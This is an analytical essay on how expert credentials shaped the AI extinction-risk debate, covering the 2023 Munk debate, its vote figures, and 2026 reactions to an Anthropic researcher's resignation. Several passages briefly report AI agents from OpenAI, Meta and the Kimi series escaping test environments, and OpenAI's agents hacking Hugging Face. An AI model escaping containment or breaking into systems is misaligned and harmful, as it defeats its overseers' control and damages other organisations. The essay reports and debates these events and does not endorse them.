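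He also denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Baboons and chimpanzees have hierarchies because evolution made them social, he said, but orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody, and the smartest people are not generally the ones who want to lead. This was a better version of his remark to Ford about testosterone, but it doesn't quite answer Omohundro's argument, which Bengio also gave Griffiths, because that argument doesn't require a machine to want power for its own sake.

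Bengio made the sharpest reply to LeCun, quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, a short commentary on the debate: "It's interesting that you've been proposing solutions to the safety problem". By proposing solutions, LeCun had accepted that there was a problem. He had admitted to Griffiths before the debate that he had not built his solution, "So we don't know if it works", but said a few sentences later that he had a solution and so was not worried. The first statement gives far too little support for the second. The escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026 was also a setback for his plan to keep early systems contained.

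LeCun also told Griffiths that today's kind of language model was "intrinsically unsafe", and he bet that more controllable designs would replace it within five years, by 2028. Such models show no sign of disappearing so far.

Bengio started from the same premise as the physicists, that the brain is a machine, and thought that people would almost certainly build machines smarter than themselves, perhaps within a few years or decades. He also made points that a cosmologist would have been less likely to know. He told Griffiths that current systems had something like human intuition. They gave quick answers that were usually good but sometimes completely wrong, and they lacked the slower thinking that people use to check an idea before acting on it. Many researchers were working on that missing part. Once it existed, digital machines would have an extra advantage, because many computers can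 share what they learn in ways people can't.

He was most concerned about misuse. If many people knew how to build such a machine, he argued, someone would eventually give it a destructive instruction, deliberately or through misunderstanding. LeCun replied that good people were more numerous and better funded, so they would have the more powerful AI, and that social networks already relied on AI to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda. Mitchell replied that terrorists could already find out how to make weapons online, and that society's many layers of institutions and technology made an attack on everyone very hard to carry out. Her reply is stronger because it doesn't assume that defence keeps pace with attack, but it does assume that AI would add little to what an attacker could find anyway, which was more or less the point in dispute.

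Mitchell was the only speaker who thought the whole subject was premature. She argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have enough common sense not to end climate change by ending humanity, because intelligence includes understanding what somebody wants and why. She said people had also wrongly predicted dangerous superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s. In her closing statement, quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*, she warned against "extrapolating to unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI".

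The supporters replied that understanding what people want is different from caring about it, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence alone would make a machine safe, but it doesn't show that a machine trained by people would be indifferent to them. Mitchell's point still counts somewhat against the cruder stories, in which a machine destroys the world by taking an order too literally.

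### Whose word the speakers relied on

Although nobody used the credential objection, all four speakers appealed to somebody's expertise, either on stage or in the interviews beforehand.

| Speaker and place | Whose expertise or record | The point |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, interview | His own and his colleagues' | Recent progress surprised the public much more than "people like us in the research" |
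| LeCun, interview | Researchers who had long thought about the danger | Hinton had begun to worry only months earlier, and others who had considered it for longer disagreed |
| Tegmark, interview | Alan Turing | Turing thought in 1951 that people would most likely lose control to machines |
| Tegmark, interview | Signatories of the extinction statement | "A who's who in AI" now shared the concern |
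| Tegmark, interview | AI researchers as forecasters | Most had thought that machines were decades away from mastering language |
| Bengio, interview | LeCun, Hinton and himself | All three thought that AI smarter than people could come in just a few years |
| Bengio, interview | Economists and AI safety researchers | It is very hard to make a machine do what people intend |
| Bengio, stage | His own career in AI | He had expected superhuman AI to be far off, until ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
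| Bengio, stage | Researchers he had asked | They gave a 10–50% probability of superhuman AI |
| Mitchell, interview | Her own investigation | A newspaper had misreported what GPT-4 did |
| Mitchell, stage | Forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s | Their predictions of dangerous superintelligence were wrong |
| Mitchell, stage | Hinton | He had played down the harm that AI was already doing |
| A supporter, stage | People who study superhuman AI | They expect it to be hard to control |

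LeCun said researchers had found recent progress "not particularly surprising", at least conceptually, while Bengio said it had changed his mind about the danger. Both had won the same prize for work in the same field, so a listener could not settle their disagreement by asking which of them had built more AI.

LeCun's remark about Hinton introduced a different qualification, how long a person has been thinking about the danger. By that standard, the cosmologist Tegmark was the better qualified of LeCun's two opponents, though LeCun presumably did not mean to rank him above Bengio. Tegmark had been writing about superintelligence since 2014, while Bengio admitted to Griffiths that he had thought through the connection between intelligence and power only in the last few months.

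Tegmark had a similar difficulty. He cited AI researchers' signatures as a reason for concern, and also cited their failure to foresee what language models would do. These points are consistent if researchers tend to underestimate AI, as he was suggesting. But a profession that misjudged the next three years so badly is not a very reliable source on extinction either, and Mitchell's examples from the 1950s show that researchers can also overestimate AI.

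Bengio's figure of 10–50% came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety. The figure was their estimate of the probability that superhuman AI would arrive. One commentator on the debate recorded it as an estimate of existential risk until Bengio corrected him.

Mitchell's appeal to her own work was the easiest for a listener to check. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell investigated and found that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even use the web. A person had prompted it step by step, suggested finding a worker through the website TaskRabbit, and typed everything in. Her conclusion depends on what happened when GPT-4 was tested, and someone with no training in AI could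 have gone through the same records.

### Talking past one another

The speakers often seemed to be answering different questions. *Munk Debate on AI* compares Tegmark's statement "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" with LeCun's that "the risk is negligible". Both could be right if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Tegmark's standard made the resolution easy to defend but of little value, since hardly anyone claims that the risk is exactly zero. The commentary suggests that they should have debated whether to slow down AI research, or whether to make the most advanced models freely available.

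Griffiths defined "existential" only after the rebuttals, when he read out Bostrom's definition, which covers more than extinction. The audience had voted once by then, and some may have voted simply on whether AI worried them.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and agreed with Tegmark and Bengio, wrote one of the more careful analyses of the debate. He compared LeCun's disagreement with Bengio to two views of fire in a modern city. An outside observer could report that fires hardly ever spread, but the fire chief has to treat their spread as a serious threat because the fire department is what prevents it. LeCun was saying that there was no existential threat because engineers would prevent it, while Tegmark and Bengio were saying that people had to recognise the threat so that engineers would prevent it.

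Byrnes also complained that all four speakers, and Griffiths, kept moving from whether AI was an existential threat to when it might become one and whether language models would be the cause, though the resolution mentioned neither timing nor language models. He wrote that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor an existential threat if astronomers found it on course to hit Earth in 2123. He thought Bengio had come close to conceding that the danger mattered only if superhuman AI was less than twenty years away. That may be a fair account of what Bengio said on stage, but before the debate Bengio told Griffiths that people needed to start work now "whether it's three years or 30 years".

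Policy caused a similar confusion, since a person can think AI is very dangerous and still oppose a pause. Byrnes was weakly against the proposed ban on training large models. He objected more strongly to Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts people from disinformation and bias. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, climate change distracts people from obesity. He added that the claim assumes the existential risk is tiny, which the debate was supposed to establish. Mitchell could fairly answer that she had argued separately that the risk is tiny. Attention is also limited, so her complaint was reasonable if she was right about the risk.

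Byrnes thought LeCun's confidence rested mainly on his proposed design, and that most of his other arguments would fail if the design did. For example, good people can't use safe AI to stop dangerous AI if nobody knows how to make safe AI. Byrnes believed LeCun's design would produce machines that pursued their own interests with no regard for people.

Byrnes wanted to discuss with Mitchell what counts as evidence, since she had asked for science in place of speculation. He asked her to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer every year. Nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, he argued, but it would be absurd to call the danger negligible. The example shows that people can have good reason to worry without such a model. However, the astronomers can see the ships, and Mitchell's complaint was that nobody could see a superintelligence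 coming.

Readers who replied to Byrnes were unhappy with his side as well. One wished Tegmark and Bengio had explained, step by step, how an AI would kill people. Byrnes answered that this was tricky and linked to a video about the problems such explanations cause. A reader who doubted that AI would cause extinction then asked whether he preferred to say that the AI would find a way because it was really smart, and told him how unconvincing that sounded. Byrnes offered an argument between the two. He wrote that companies are trying to build AIs that can do everything people do, that nobody has a great plan for checking whether such AIs mean well, and that there may one day be billions of them, many with robot bodies. By then, he wrote, extinction should at least be considered a possibility. The sceptic called this the most convincing version of the argument but still did not accept it for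 extinction. The sceptic did think that it worked for smaller catastrophes, and that the public would not care much whether AI killed everyone or one person in a hundred.

In *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Scarfe and Foster objected to the lack of detail from the sceptical side. They said that the speakers had discussed possibilities instead of probabilities based on evidence, and had said too little about what language models could do. This is true of much of the evening, though a public debate with six-minute openings was unlikely to cover these questions in depth.

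### The two votes

In the first vote, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it. Griffiths also asked whether people might change their minds during the debate, and 92% said they might.

The second vote failed when the voting page would not load after the closing statements. People were supposed to vote by scanning a code with their phones, and Griffiths had warned them not to use the hall's Wi-Fi in case it became overloaded. He asked for a show of hands, could not make out a clear winner, and called the debate a draw for the time being. He promised to email a ballot within a day to everyone who had bought a ticket.

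Several different results then circulated. Viewers of the recording first reported figures of 61% to 39%, a shift of six points. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, written a week later, gave the opponents a gain of four. The organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), lists the official result as a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. Rounding could account for the difference between three and four. If support fell from 66.6% to 63.4%, for example, the two votes would round to 67% and 63%, four points apart, but the actual swing would be 3.2 points.

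Munk Debates (2023) also announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. But three percentage points was the net change, and more people could have switched sides, since switches in opposite directions cancel out.

The organisers did not say how many people returned the emailed ballot, and this matters a good deal. Suppose that 400 did, that they were a random sample of the audience, and that nobody in the hall had changed their mind. True support would still be 67%, but a sample of 400 would rarely show exactly that. The standard error, which measures how far such a sample typically strays, is

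√(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.024, or about 2.4 points.

About 95% of such samples would fall between roughly 62% and 72% (within 1.96 standard errors), and 64% is well inside that range. Chance alone would produce a gap of three points or more about one time in five. With around 950 ballots, a three-point gap would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, people who fill in a ballot the next day may differ from those who don't, and more ballots would not correct for that.

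The swing might also be real but unrelated to which side argued better. Robert Wiblin, commenting on one analysis of the debate, pointed out that the larger side has more people to lose. If both teams were equally persuasive and one in ten people on each side switched, the supporters would lose 6.7 points and gain 3.3, giving the opponents a net gain of 3.4 points, which is almost exactly what happened.

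It is even harder to tell from these numbers how anyone's credentials affected the vote. The audience voted on a resolution rather than on the four speakers, and each team included a winner of the same Turing Award. Somebody who moved towards LeCun's side may have trusted his experience, liked his comparison with jet engines, or found Tegmark irritating. Separating these reasons would take an experiment like Hovland and Weiss's, in which only the description of the speaker changed.

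Wiblin was commenting on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by von Wendt (2023), who supported Tegmark and Bengio and had expected them to win easily. Von Wendt thought that Mitchell's dismissiveness had made LeCun look moderate by comparison, and that the opponents had relied on familiar rules of thumb, such as the idea that people always fear new technology. He admitted that he was heavily biased and that the result was inconclusive. In the replies, a self-described sceptic about AI doom answered that Tegmark's history of ever deadlier weapons was just as much a rule of thumb and that both were weak evidence, which seems right. An attendee who could not load the voting page advised readers not to give the final vote too much weight.

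The sceptic thought that Bengio had been the best of the four, calm and open about his uncertainty, and that Tegmark had relied too much on speculation and "appeals to authority". Another commenter, who was sympathetic to the warning, wrote that Tegmark probably came across as the "weak-link", especially beside "3 other AI experts", and was less fluent than the others. LeCun and Mitchell did not criticise Tegmark's background, but this commenter counted it against him despite being on his side. The commenter would have preferred the AI researcher Stuart Russell, partly for his "impeccable credentials". Russell had debated Mitchell on an earlier Munk Debates podcast.

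## After leading AI researchers joined the warning, 2023 to 2026

Geoffrey Hinton had begun giving the same warning as Bengio and Tegmark seven weeks before the Munk debate. Sceptics had once complained that the people giving the warning did not work in AI, but by the autumn of 2026 several were complaining that the warning came from people who worked in the field.

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed position

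Hinton said he had resigned from Google to share his concerns, Fortune (2023) reported. He had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were now very close to human intelligence and would far surpass it, and he asked, "How do we survive that?" At a conference the same week, he said he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the human brain, according to MIT Sloan.

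Hinton told the BBC he thought machines had an advantage because copies of a digital model can each learn from different material and then share all of it at once, whereas one person learning Greek doesn't improve anyone else's. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying it was "as if you had 10,000 people" and everybody automatically knew whatever any one of them had learned.

Rees had reached a similar conclusion from the chemistry of living brains, whereas Hinton started from the way neural networks learn. Hinton's argument explains how a machine could know more than any person, but not why it would do harm. In these first interviews he also talked about people misusing AI, and he could not see how to prevent it. He regretted his life's work for that reason, and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

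Bengio, who had been a sceptic in 2016, said ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. In May 2023 he published an essay on how "rogue" AIs might arise. He defined them as autonomous systems that could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans" and perhaps endanger the whole species.

After language models did things they had not expected, both men changed their estimate of how soon a very capable machine might exist. Neither had discovered a new argument for the danger, and Omohundro's point about survival and resources had circulated for years. Experience building AI is more relevant to estimating when such a machine might arrive than to most of the dispute, though the size of the change also shows how uncertain their earlier estimates had been.

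### LeCun's replies in 2023

LeCun kept using the credential objection for a while. He called people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". He said it was a "simple fact" that the people terrified of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) were rarely the ones who built AI models. jai quoted both remarks in a video script on the Effective Altruism Forum and replied that LeCun was misrepresenting his field. LeCun's two fellow prizewinners were worried, as were the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

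LeCun had said "rarely", so five famous exceptions don't refute his claim. But even if the claim were true, it would prove little. Someone terrified of AGI has an obvious reason not to spend a career building it, so builders could be calmer than everyone else whether or not the danger was real.

In a TIME interview that year (*Yann LeCun*), LeCun said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes "real talent and real expertise". He considered people who called AI unsafe naive about this. He added that many AI researchers, such as Hinton and Bengio, could not imagine how to make advanced systems safe, whereas he had thought about it for years. By this standard, a credible speaker needed not only to have built AI but also to know how to make it safe, which few people besides LeCun claimed to know.

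The comparison does little to support his argument. A passenger who can't design an engine can still refuse to board an untested aircraft. TIME's editors also added a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error that made aviation safe.

LeCun was more helpful when the interviewer asked why he and Hinton disagreed. He said that Hinton considered language models more intelligent than LeCun did, and was more optimistic that they could lead to human-level AI. LeCun thought such models were an "off-ramp" from the road to real intelligence. This disagreement is about the technology, so later models can provide evidence on it. LeCun also admitted that the models' success had surprised people in the field, including him, which is more than he conceded to Griffiths before the Munk debate.

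In an October 2023 exchange with Tegmark on X, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, or bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to restrain. In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he told Tegmark, "You, Geoff, and Yoshua are giving ammunition" to those who wanted to ban open AI research and development. He feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control everyone's "digital diet".

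In this post, LeCun accused the cosmologist and the two Turing Award winners alike of helping the lobbyists, a charge that did not depend on whether they had built AI. Futurism thought he had a point, since a handful of companies were taking a growing share of the industry. At about the same time, Ng said that large technology companies were exaggerating the risk of extinction, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

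LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the matter, because it gave its models away and a ban on open models would have damaged its strategy. He told TIME that working there coloured his opinion "to some extent". He has since left and holds the same opinion, which suggests the job was not the main reason for it.

### A resignation in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years at Anthropic and OpenAI on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and people in the industry were already uneasy. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote hours before Coxon's announcement that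 he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded measured in the press were more frightened in private. By his account, they kept building it because many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while those at Anthropic had, but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to develop it first. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

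The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend.) "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, and he put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

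In *I Agree With Jacob*, the pseudonymous blogger paddo (2026) reported that Coxon's thread had 169 million views after five days, 28 times as many as an earlier safety researcher's resignation from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan under which the company would keep building. Some details became inaccurate as the story spread. For example, paddo's summary applies Hubinger's 10% estimate to "this decade", which had three or four years left, but Hubinger's estimate covered ten years.

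Coxon's job made him a much better authority on some of his claims than on others. He was in a good position to know how the companies behaved and what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger and Amodei largely confirmed his account of those beliefs. His three years of pretraining research gave him some knowledge relevant to whether AI will kill everyone, but no special ability to predict it.

Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that anyone who ignored the experts on AI risk would be a "moron". He was following the advice the sceptics had given the public for ten years, to listen to people who build AI.

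The estimates were also less comparable than they looked. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set Hubinger's estimate beside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, Musk's figure of up to 20%, and Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hinton has also given more than one number. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, report on its website that Hinton's independent assessment is above 50%. His lower figure presumably allows for colleagues who disagree with him. If so, anyone who averages it with those colleagues' estimates will count their opinions twice.

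### Ball, Bender, Jordan and LeCun

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) attacked the habit of trusting people because they build AI. According to the summary under his headline, working in the industry makes them "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball believed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but complained that journalists did not question them. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to the recent hack. Ball wrote that he could have made up that story himself with no inside knowledge. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number either.

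Those examples show that a job at Anthropic does not make someone an authority on extinction, but not that it makes anyone less reliable than a person picked at random, as the summary claims. Ball came closer to an argument for that claim three weeks later in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, writing that the industry had cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose technology was beyond ordinary understanding, and had come to believe it. On this account, insiders exaggerate the danger because they overestimate their own genius. That might be true of some chief executives, but it fits Hubinger badly, since he was admitting that his team did not know how to solve the problem.

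Ball did not favor outsiders. He also complained that people had treated Hawking's "regular prophecies" as seriously as a guru's.

He quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a longstanding critic of the industry, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The word "constructed" fits what had happened to Coxon. Few people outside his field had heard of him on 7 September, but within days broadcasters were asking him how the world might end. The newspapers that put Hawking's name in their headlines in 2015 did much the same, though they had a different idea of who counts as an expert.

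Michael Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who spent most of his career at Berkeley and now works at a French national research institute, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies had come from philosophy or the humanities and did no engineering. He said they sat around discussing science fiction like Parisians in the cafés of the 1920s. He dismissed Hinton partly because he had never created a company offering "real services for real people". He was gentler with Bengio, calling him "a little different" because he took action on safety.

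In his latest reply, on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. In his view, the agents had done what people asked, inside badly designed test environments. He said that people in AI safety usually had "an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. He called the movement "super toxic", said that its followers in AI companies suffered from paranoia, and called Amodei "completely deluded".

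LeCun could hardly repeat his old objection about credentials against Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models were among the strongest in the world, so he talked about Amodei's state of mind and family. Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president, is married to a co-founder of a large funder with ties to effective altruism. Amodei denies being an effective altruist. Even if he were one, that would explain where he first heard the argument but wouldn't show that it is wrong.

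Sceptics who think building AI is necessary but not sufficient for sound judgment can consistently dismiss both Hawking, who never built it, and Amodei, who does. They then need to say what else is necessary, and the critics of 2026 gave three main answers.

### Commercial motive

Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a price that might value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for calculated fear marketing, and many others saw it as a public relations disaster. On the first reading, warning that a product might end the world is a way of advertising how powerful it is. Bender had been making a version of this argument for years. The *Columbia Journalism Review* quoted her earlier description of AI executives shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, pollution and bias. In 2026 she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belonged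 to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reported.

Jordan suspected that listed companies had a more specific motive. They have to report to shareholders every quarter, and could excuse missed targets by saying they were working to save humanity. He also thought calls to slow the industry down were "theater" from companies that wanted to control their own regulation.

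The best reply concerns dates. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepted that AI companies are flawed messengers, but noted that Hubinger had issued such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that a model which thought it could kill people would do it. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not exist at the time, and there were no shares to promote. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is the sort of tie that the whole argument is about.)

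LeCun unexpectedly gave a reason to think the warnings are sincere. He told Forlini that chief executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the warnings cost the companies money, and the people who give them probably mean what they say. Forlini also cited a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun took such distress as a sign of poor judgment, but it is at least a sign of sincerity, which counts against the claim that the warnings are marketing.

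Jordan argued that staff who resign claim to be giving up money when they already have their stock options. This is a fair point about sacrifice, but people who hold options in an AI company and call for a ban on improving AI are risking the value of those options. Holding options therefore makes them less likely to exaggerate, unless they expect fear to push the price up.

Motive is a more serious concern with the companies' reason for continuing development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that people who hear a company warn of catastrophe while it spends hundreds of billions on faster development conclude that the company is either hypocritical or advertising. Coxon's explanation was that the companies believe in the danger and also believe that somebody worse will get there first. The second belief may be correct, but it lets the people who hold it keep very well-paid jobs,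 so a listener has more reason to suspect it than the belief in the danger, which is inconvenient to those who hold it.

### Group belief

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter about the field, made the most careful version of this charge in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He thought Coxon was acting with good intentions. But he reported that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agreed that people at those companies had a "religious energy", and he argued that being surrounded by it would impair anyone's understanding of technical progress. He considered the chance of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but he wanted people to debate AI-caused disasters such as attacks on power grids or biological weapons.

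In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and author Cal Newport wrote that the more he talked to sources connected to the companies, the more he thought futurist ideas drove their irresponsible behaviour more than money did. He called their staff "far too weird" to act reasonably and wanted the government to intervene. Although he dismissed the insiders' warning, his conclusion was fairly close to Coxon's.

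Agreement among colleagues at Anthropic is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Newton wrote that the company's sense of doom attracts talent, so many of its staff were presumably worried before they joined. In 2015, a commenter raised the same problem with Scott Alexander's list.

Hinton's and Bengio's fears are harder to explain this way. Both worked in the field for decades without such fears, and both changed their minds while working at their own universities and, in Hinton's case, at Google. LeCun himself said that Hinton, who changed his mind in 2023, had overestimated language models, and did not blame a movement.

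Lambert also conceded that the researchers who bet earliest on AI had been "right again and again" about what it would be able to do, and were better at forecasting it than he was. That record is surprising if life in these companies distorts people's understanding of technical progress. Lambert answered that they could still be wrong about the next step. They expect AI that does AI research to improve itself faster and faster, but he expects the gains to fade, because models that are superhuman at mathematics and programming remain weak at intuition and creativity, and because people still have to decide how a company uses its computers. This is a better reason to doubt them than their religious energy, and it would apply equally if they were all level-headed.

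One of Newport's readers also disputed his claim that superintelligence was "many, many key technical innovations away", commenting that the best models had scored under 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, in early 2026 and had solved it by September. The reader added that models from Meta and from the Chinese Kimi series had also escaped their test environments, so the peculiar culture of two companies could not be the whole explanation.

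### Narrow experience

Jordan's remark about Hinton is a new form of the credential objection. In 2015, the objection was that a speaker had not built AI. Hinton has done that about as thoroughly as anyone alive, but Jordan expected him to have built a business too.

Experience of that kind is relevant to some questions, because people who have run large services know how products fail and how organisations catch the failures. Jordan used this well when he said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad they got. But the experience is not relevant to Hinton's argument about copies that pool what they learn. Jordan answered that argument directly, saying that Hinton believed people had worked out how the brain operates, could reproduce it in silicon, and could combine many copies to get exponential growth, and that none of these steps was credible. He gave no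 reasons for rejecting the steps, though, and those reasons would help a listener more than knowing that Hinton has no company.

His description of young staff also doesn't fit Coxon, the person he was discussing. Coxon had spent three years training models and had not come to talk philosophy at Anthropic.

Ball also made a broader complaint about narrow expertise. He wrote that Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, had dismayed drug developers by forecasting that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, and that Hinton's claims about consciousness leave cognitive scientists with "their heads in their hands". AI researchers who make such claims are relying on authority earned in another field, roughly as cosmologists do when they make claims about neural networks.

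Defenders reply that insiders see things nobody else can. Axios pointed out that the large AI companies work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months in advance, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders can't see. This helps them judge what AI will soon be able to do, but it doesn't help listeners until an insider describes what they saw. Coxon had the chance to do that on CNN, but he used an incident that everybody already knew about. Ball considered this a failure, though it did let viewers look up the incident instead of taking Coxon's word for it.

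Ball wrote that Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air". It was a personal estimate, which nobody can check without seeing the reasoning. The same objection applies to the sceptics. Lambert considered the probability too low to discuss and LeCun had "zero concerns", but neither gave a calculation.

### Whether anyone could satisfy both standards

Hawking had no shares in an AI company and no colleagues at one, so he would have met most of the standards for credibility applied in 2026. He did not meet the 2015 standard, which was expertise in AI. Amodei has that expertise, but he runs an AI company and so falls far short of the 2026 standards.

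The two standards conflict because the surest way to learn about the strongest models is to work at one of the few companies that have them. Employees there get a salary, shares and colleagues who share the same beliefs. Someone who resigns loses the salary but may keep the shares and the friends, and their knowledge starts to go out of date. Hinton has been free to speak since he left Google in 2023, but he has not worked on its models since then.

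Bengio probably comes closest. He helped invent the technology, made his career at a university, and joined the warning late, reversing his earlier opinion. Even Jordan made an exception for him. But LeCun attributed Bengio's fears to politics in April 2023, and later that year to a failure to imagine how AI could be made safe. A determined critic could now add that Bengio has staked his reputation on the danger.

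If people may listen only to someone who knows the latest systems intimately, has no stake in them and has no friends who build them, they will have to ignore everyone who says AI is safe or unsafe. Among the sceptics, LeCun runs an AI company and told Forlini that frightening talk is bad for the industry. Jordan has fewer obvious interests, but he doesn't work at the companies whose unreleased models are in dispute.

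*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page by Soares and Yudkowsky accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends judging the arguments rather than relying on expert agreement. Practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they write, would have agreed that nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the three people who shared a Turing Award for deep learning cannot agree about superintelligence. They conclude from this disagreement that the field is immature, and that it is alarming for an immature field to produce ever more powerful machines. That is a good reason not to find the disagreement comforting, but it is also a reason to doubt anyone who is very confident about the outcome, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

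In October 2026, Scott Alexander tried a different method from his 2015 list. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) examined what Pinker, a psychologist and sceptic, had said about earlier models, although he could have raised the old objection that Pinker does not build AI. He accused Pinker of having doubted since 2019 that AI would get much more intelligent, including in a 2022 debate about whether larger models would learn to solve simple sums. The models then improved each time. A record of this kind can count against an insider as easily as an outsider, and it doesn't depend on anybody's motives.

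Listeners can also look for points on which people with opposite interests agree. Coxon thinks AI may kill everyone and Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but both say that the leading companies are behaving irresponsibly. LeCun and Jordan, who also reject the talk of extinction, blame bad engineering for the July hack. Ball quoted Melanie Mitchell, LeCun's partner in the Munk debate, as saying that OpenAI "did not have proper security measures in place". Listeners therefore don't have to trust either camp to accept the charge of carelessness, though those who cannot assess the argument behind the estimate of extinction would still have to take that estimate on trust.

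## Who counts as a physicist and who as an AI researcher

The credential objection depends on being able to tell physicists and AI researchers apart. This is easy with Hawking, because he published no machine learning research. Tegmark is harder to place, and descriptions of him differ. The website Edge presents him as a cosmologist whose research is "focused on precision cosmology". e-Discovery Team's *Do You Agree With The Petition To Pause ChatGPT Development?* (2023) reprinted a list of pause letter signatories that gives his affiliation as an MIT centre for artificial intelligence. The organisers of the Munk debate called him both a physicist and an AI researcher. His papers are a better guide than these labels, because they are dated and other researchers have tested several of them.

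### Tegmark's move into machine learning

Tegmark spent about 25 years on cosmology and quantum information before he turned to machine learning. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016), the earliest of his well-known papers in the new field, came out in August 2016, more than two years after his newspaper article with Hawking. It starts from the puzzle that neural networks recognise cats quite well with only thousands or millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A grey picture with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, and an arbitrary rule for recognising cats would need a separate entry for each form.

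They answered that the pictures people care about are a tiny and orderly part of all possible pictures, because the laws of physics that produce them are simple. For example, things mostly affect their neighbours, and the same laws hold everywhere. Neural networks happen to be good at handling this kind of simplicity. The paper also explains why stacking many layers helps. A network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ neurons to multiply n numbers together, so multiplying 20 numbers takes more than a million. A deeper network can multiply them two at a time, with about four neurons for each multiplication, so it needs only about 80.

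*Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"* (2016) soon accused Lin and Tegmark of an error in physics. They had criticised other researchers' comparison between neural networks and renormalisation, a way of describing a material at coarser and coarser scales, and the reply said they had misunderstood the procedure. It did not discuss the rest of their paper. Lin and Tegmark's general idea has lasted. In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) also argued that networks succeed on new pictures because of the structure of real images, and noted that researchers still had little consensus on the question.

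Lin and colleagues distinguished what a neural network can express, how many neurons that takes, and how quickly it can learn, but addressed only the first two. The case for existential risk depends mostly on what goals a system acquires in training, which is a question about learning. The paper therefore made Tegmark a contributor to neural network theory but gave him little evidence about that risk.

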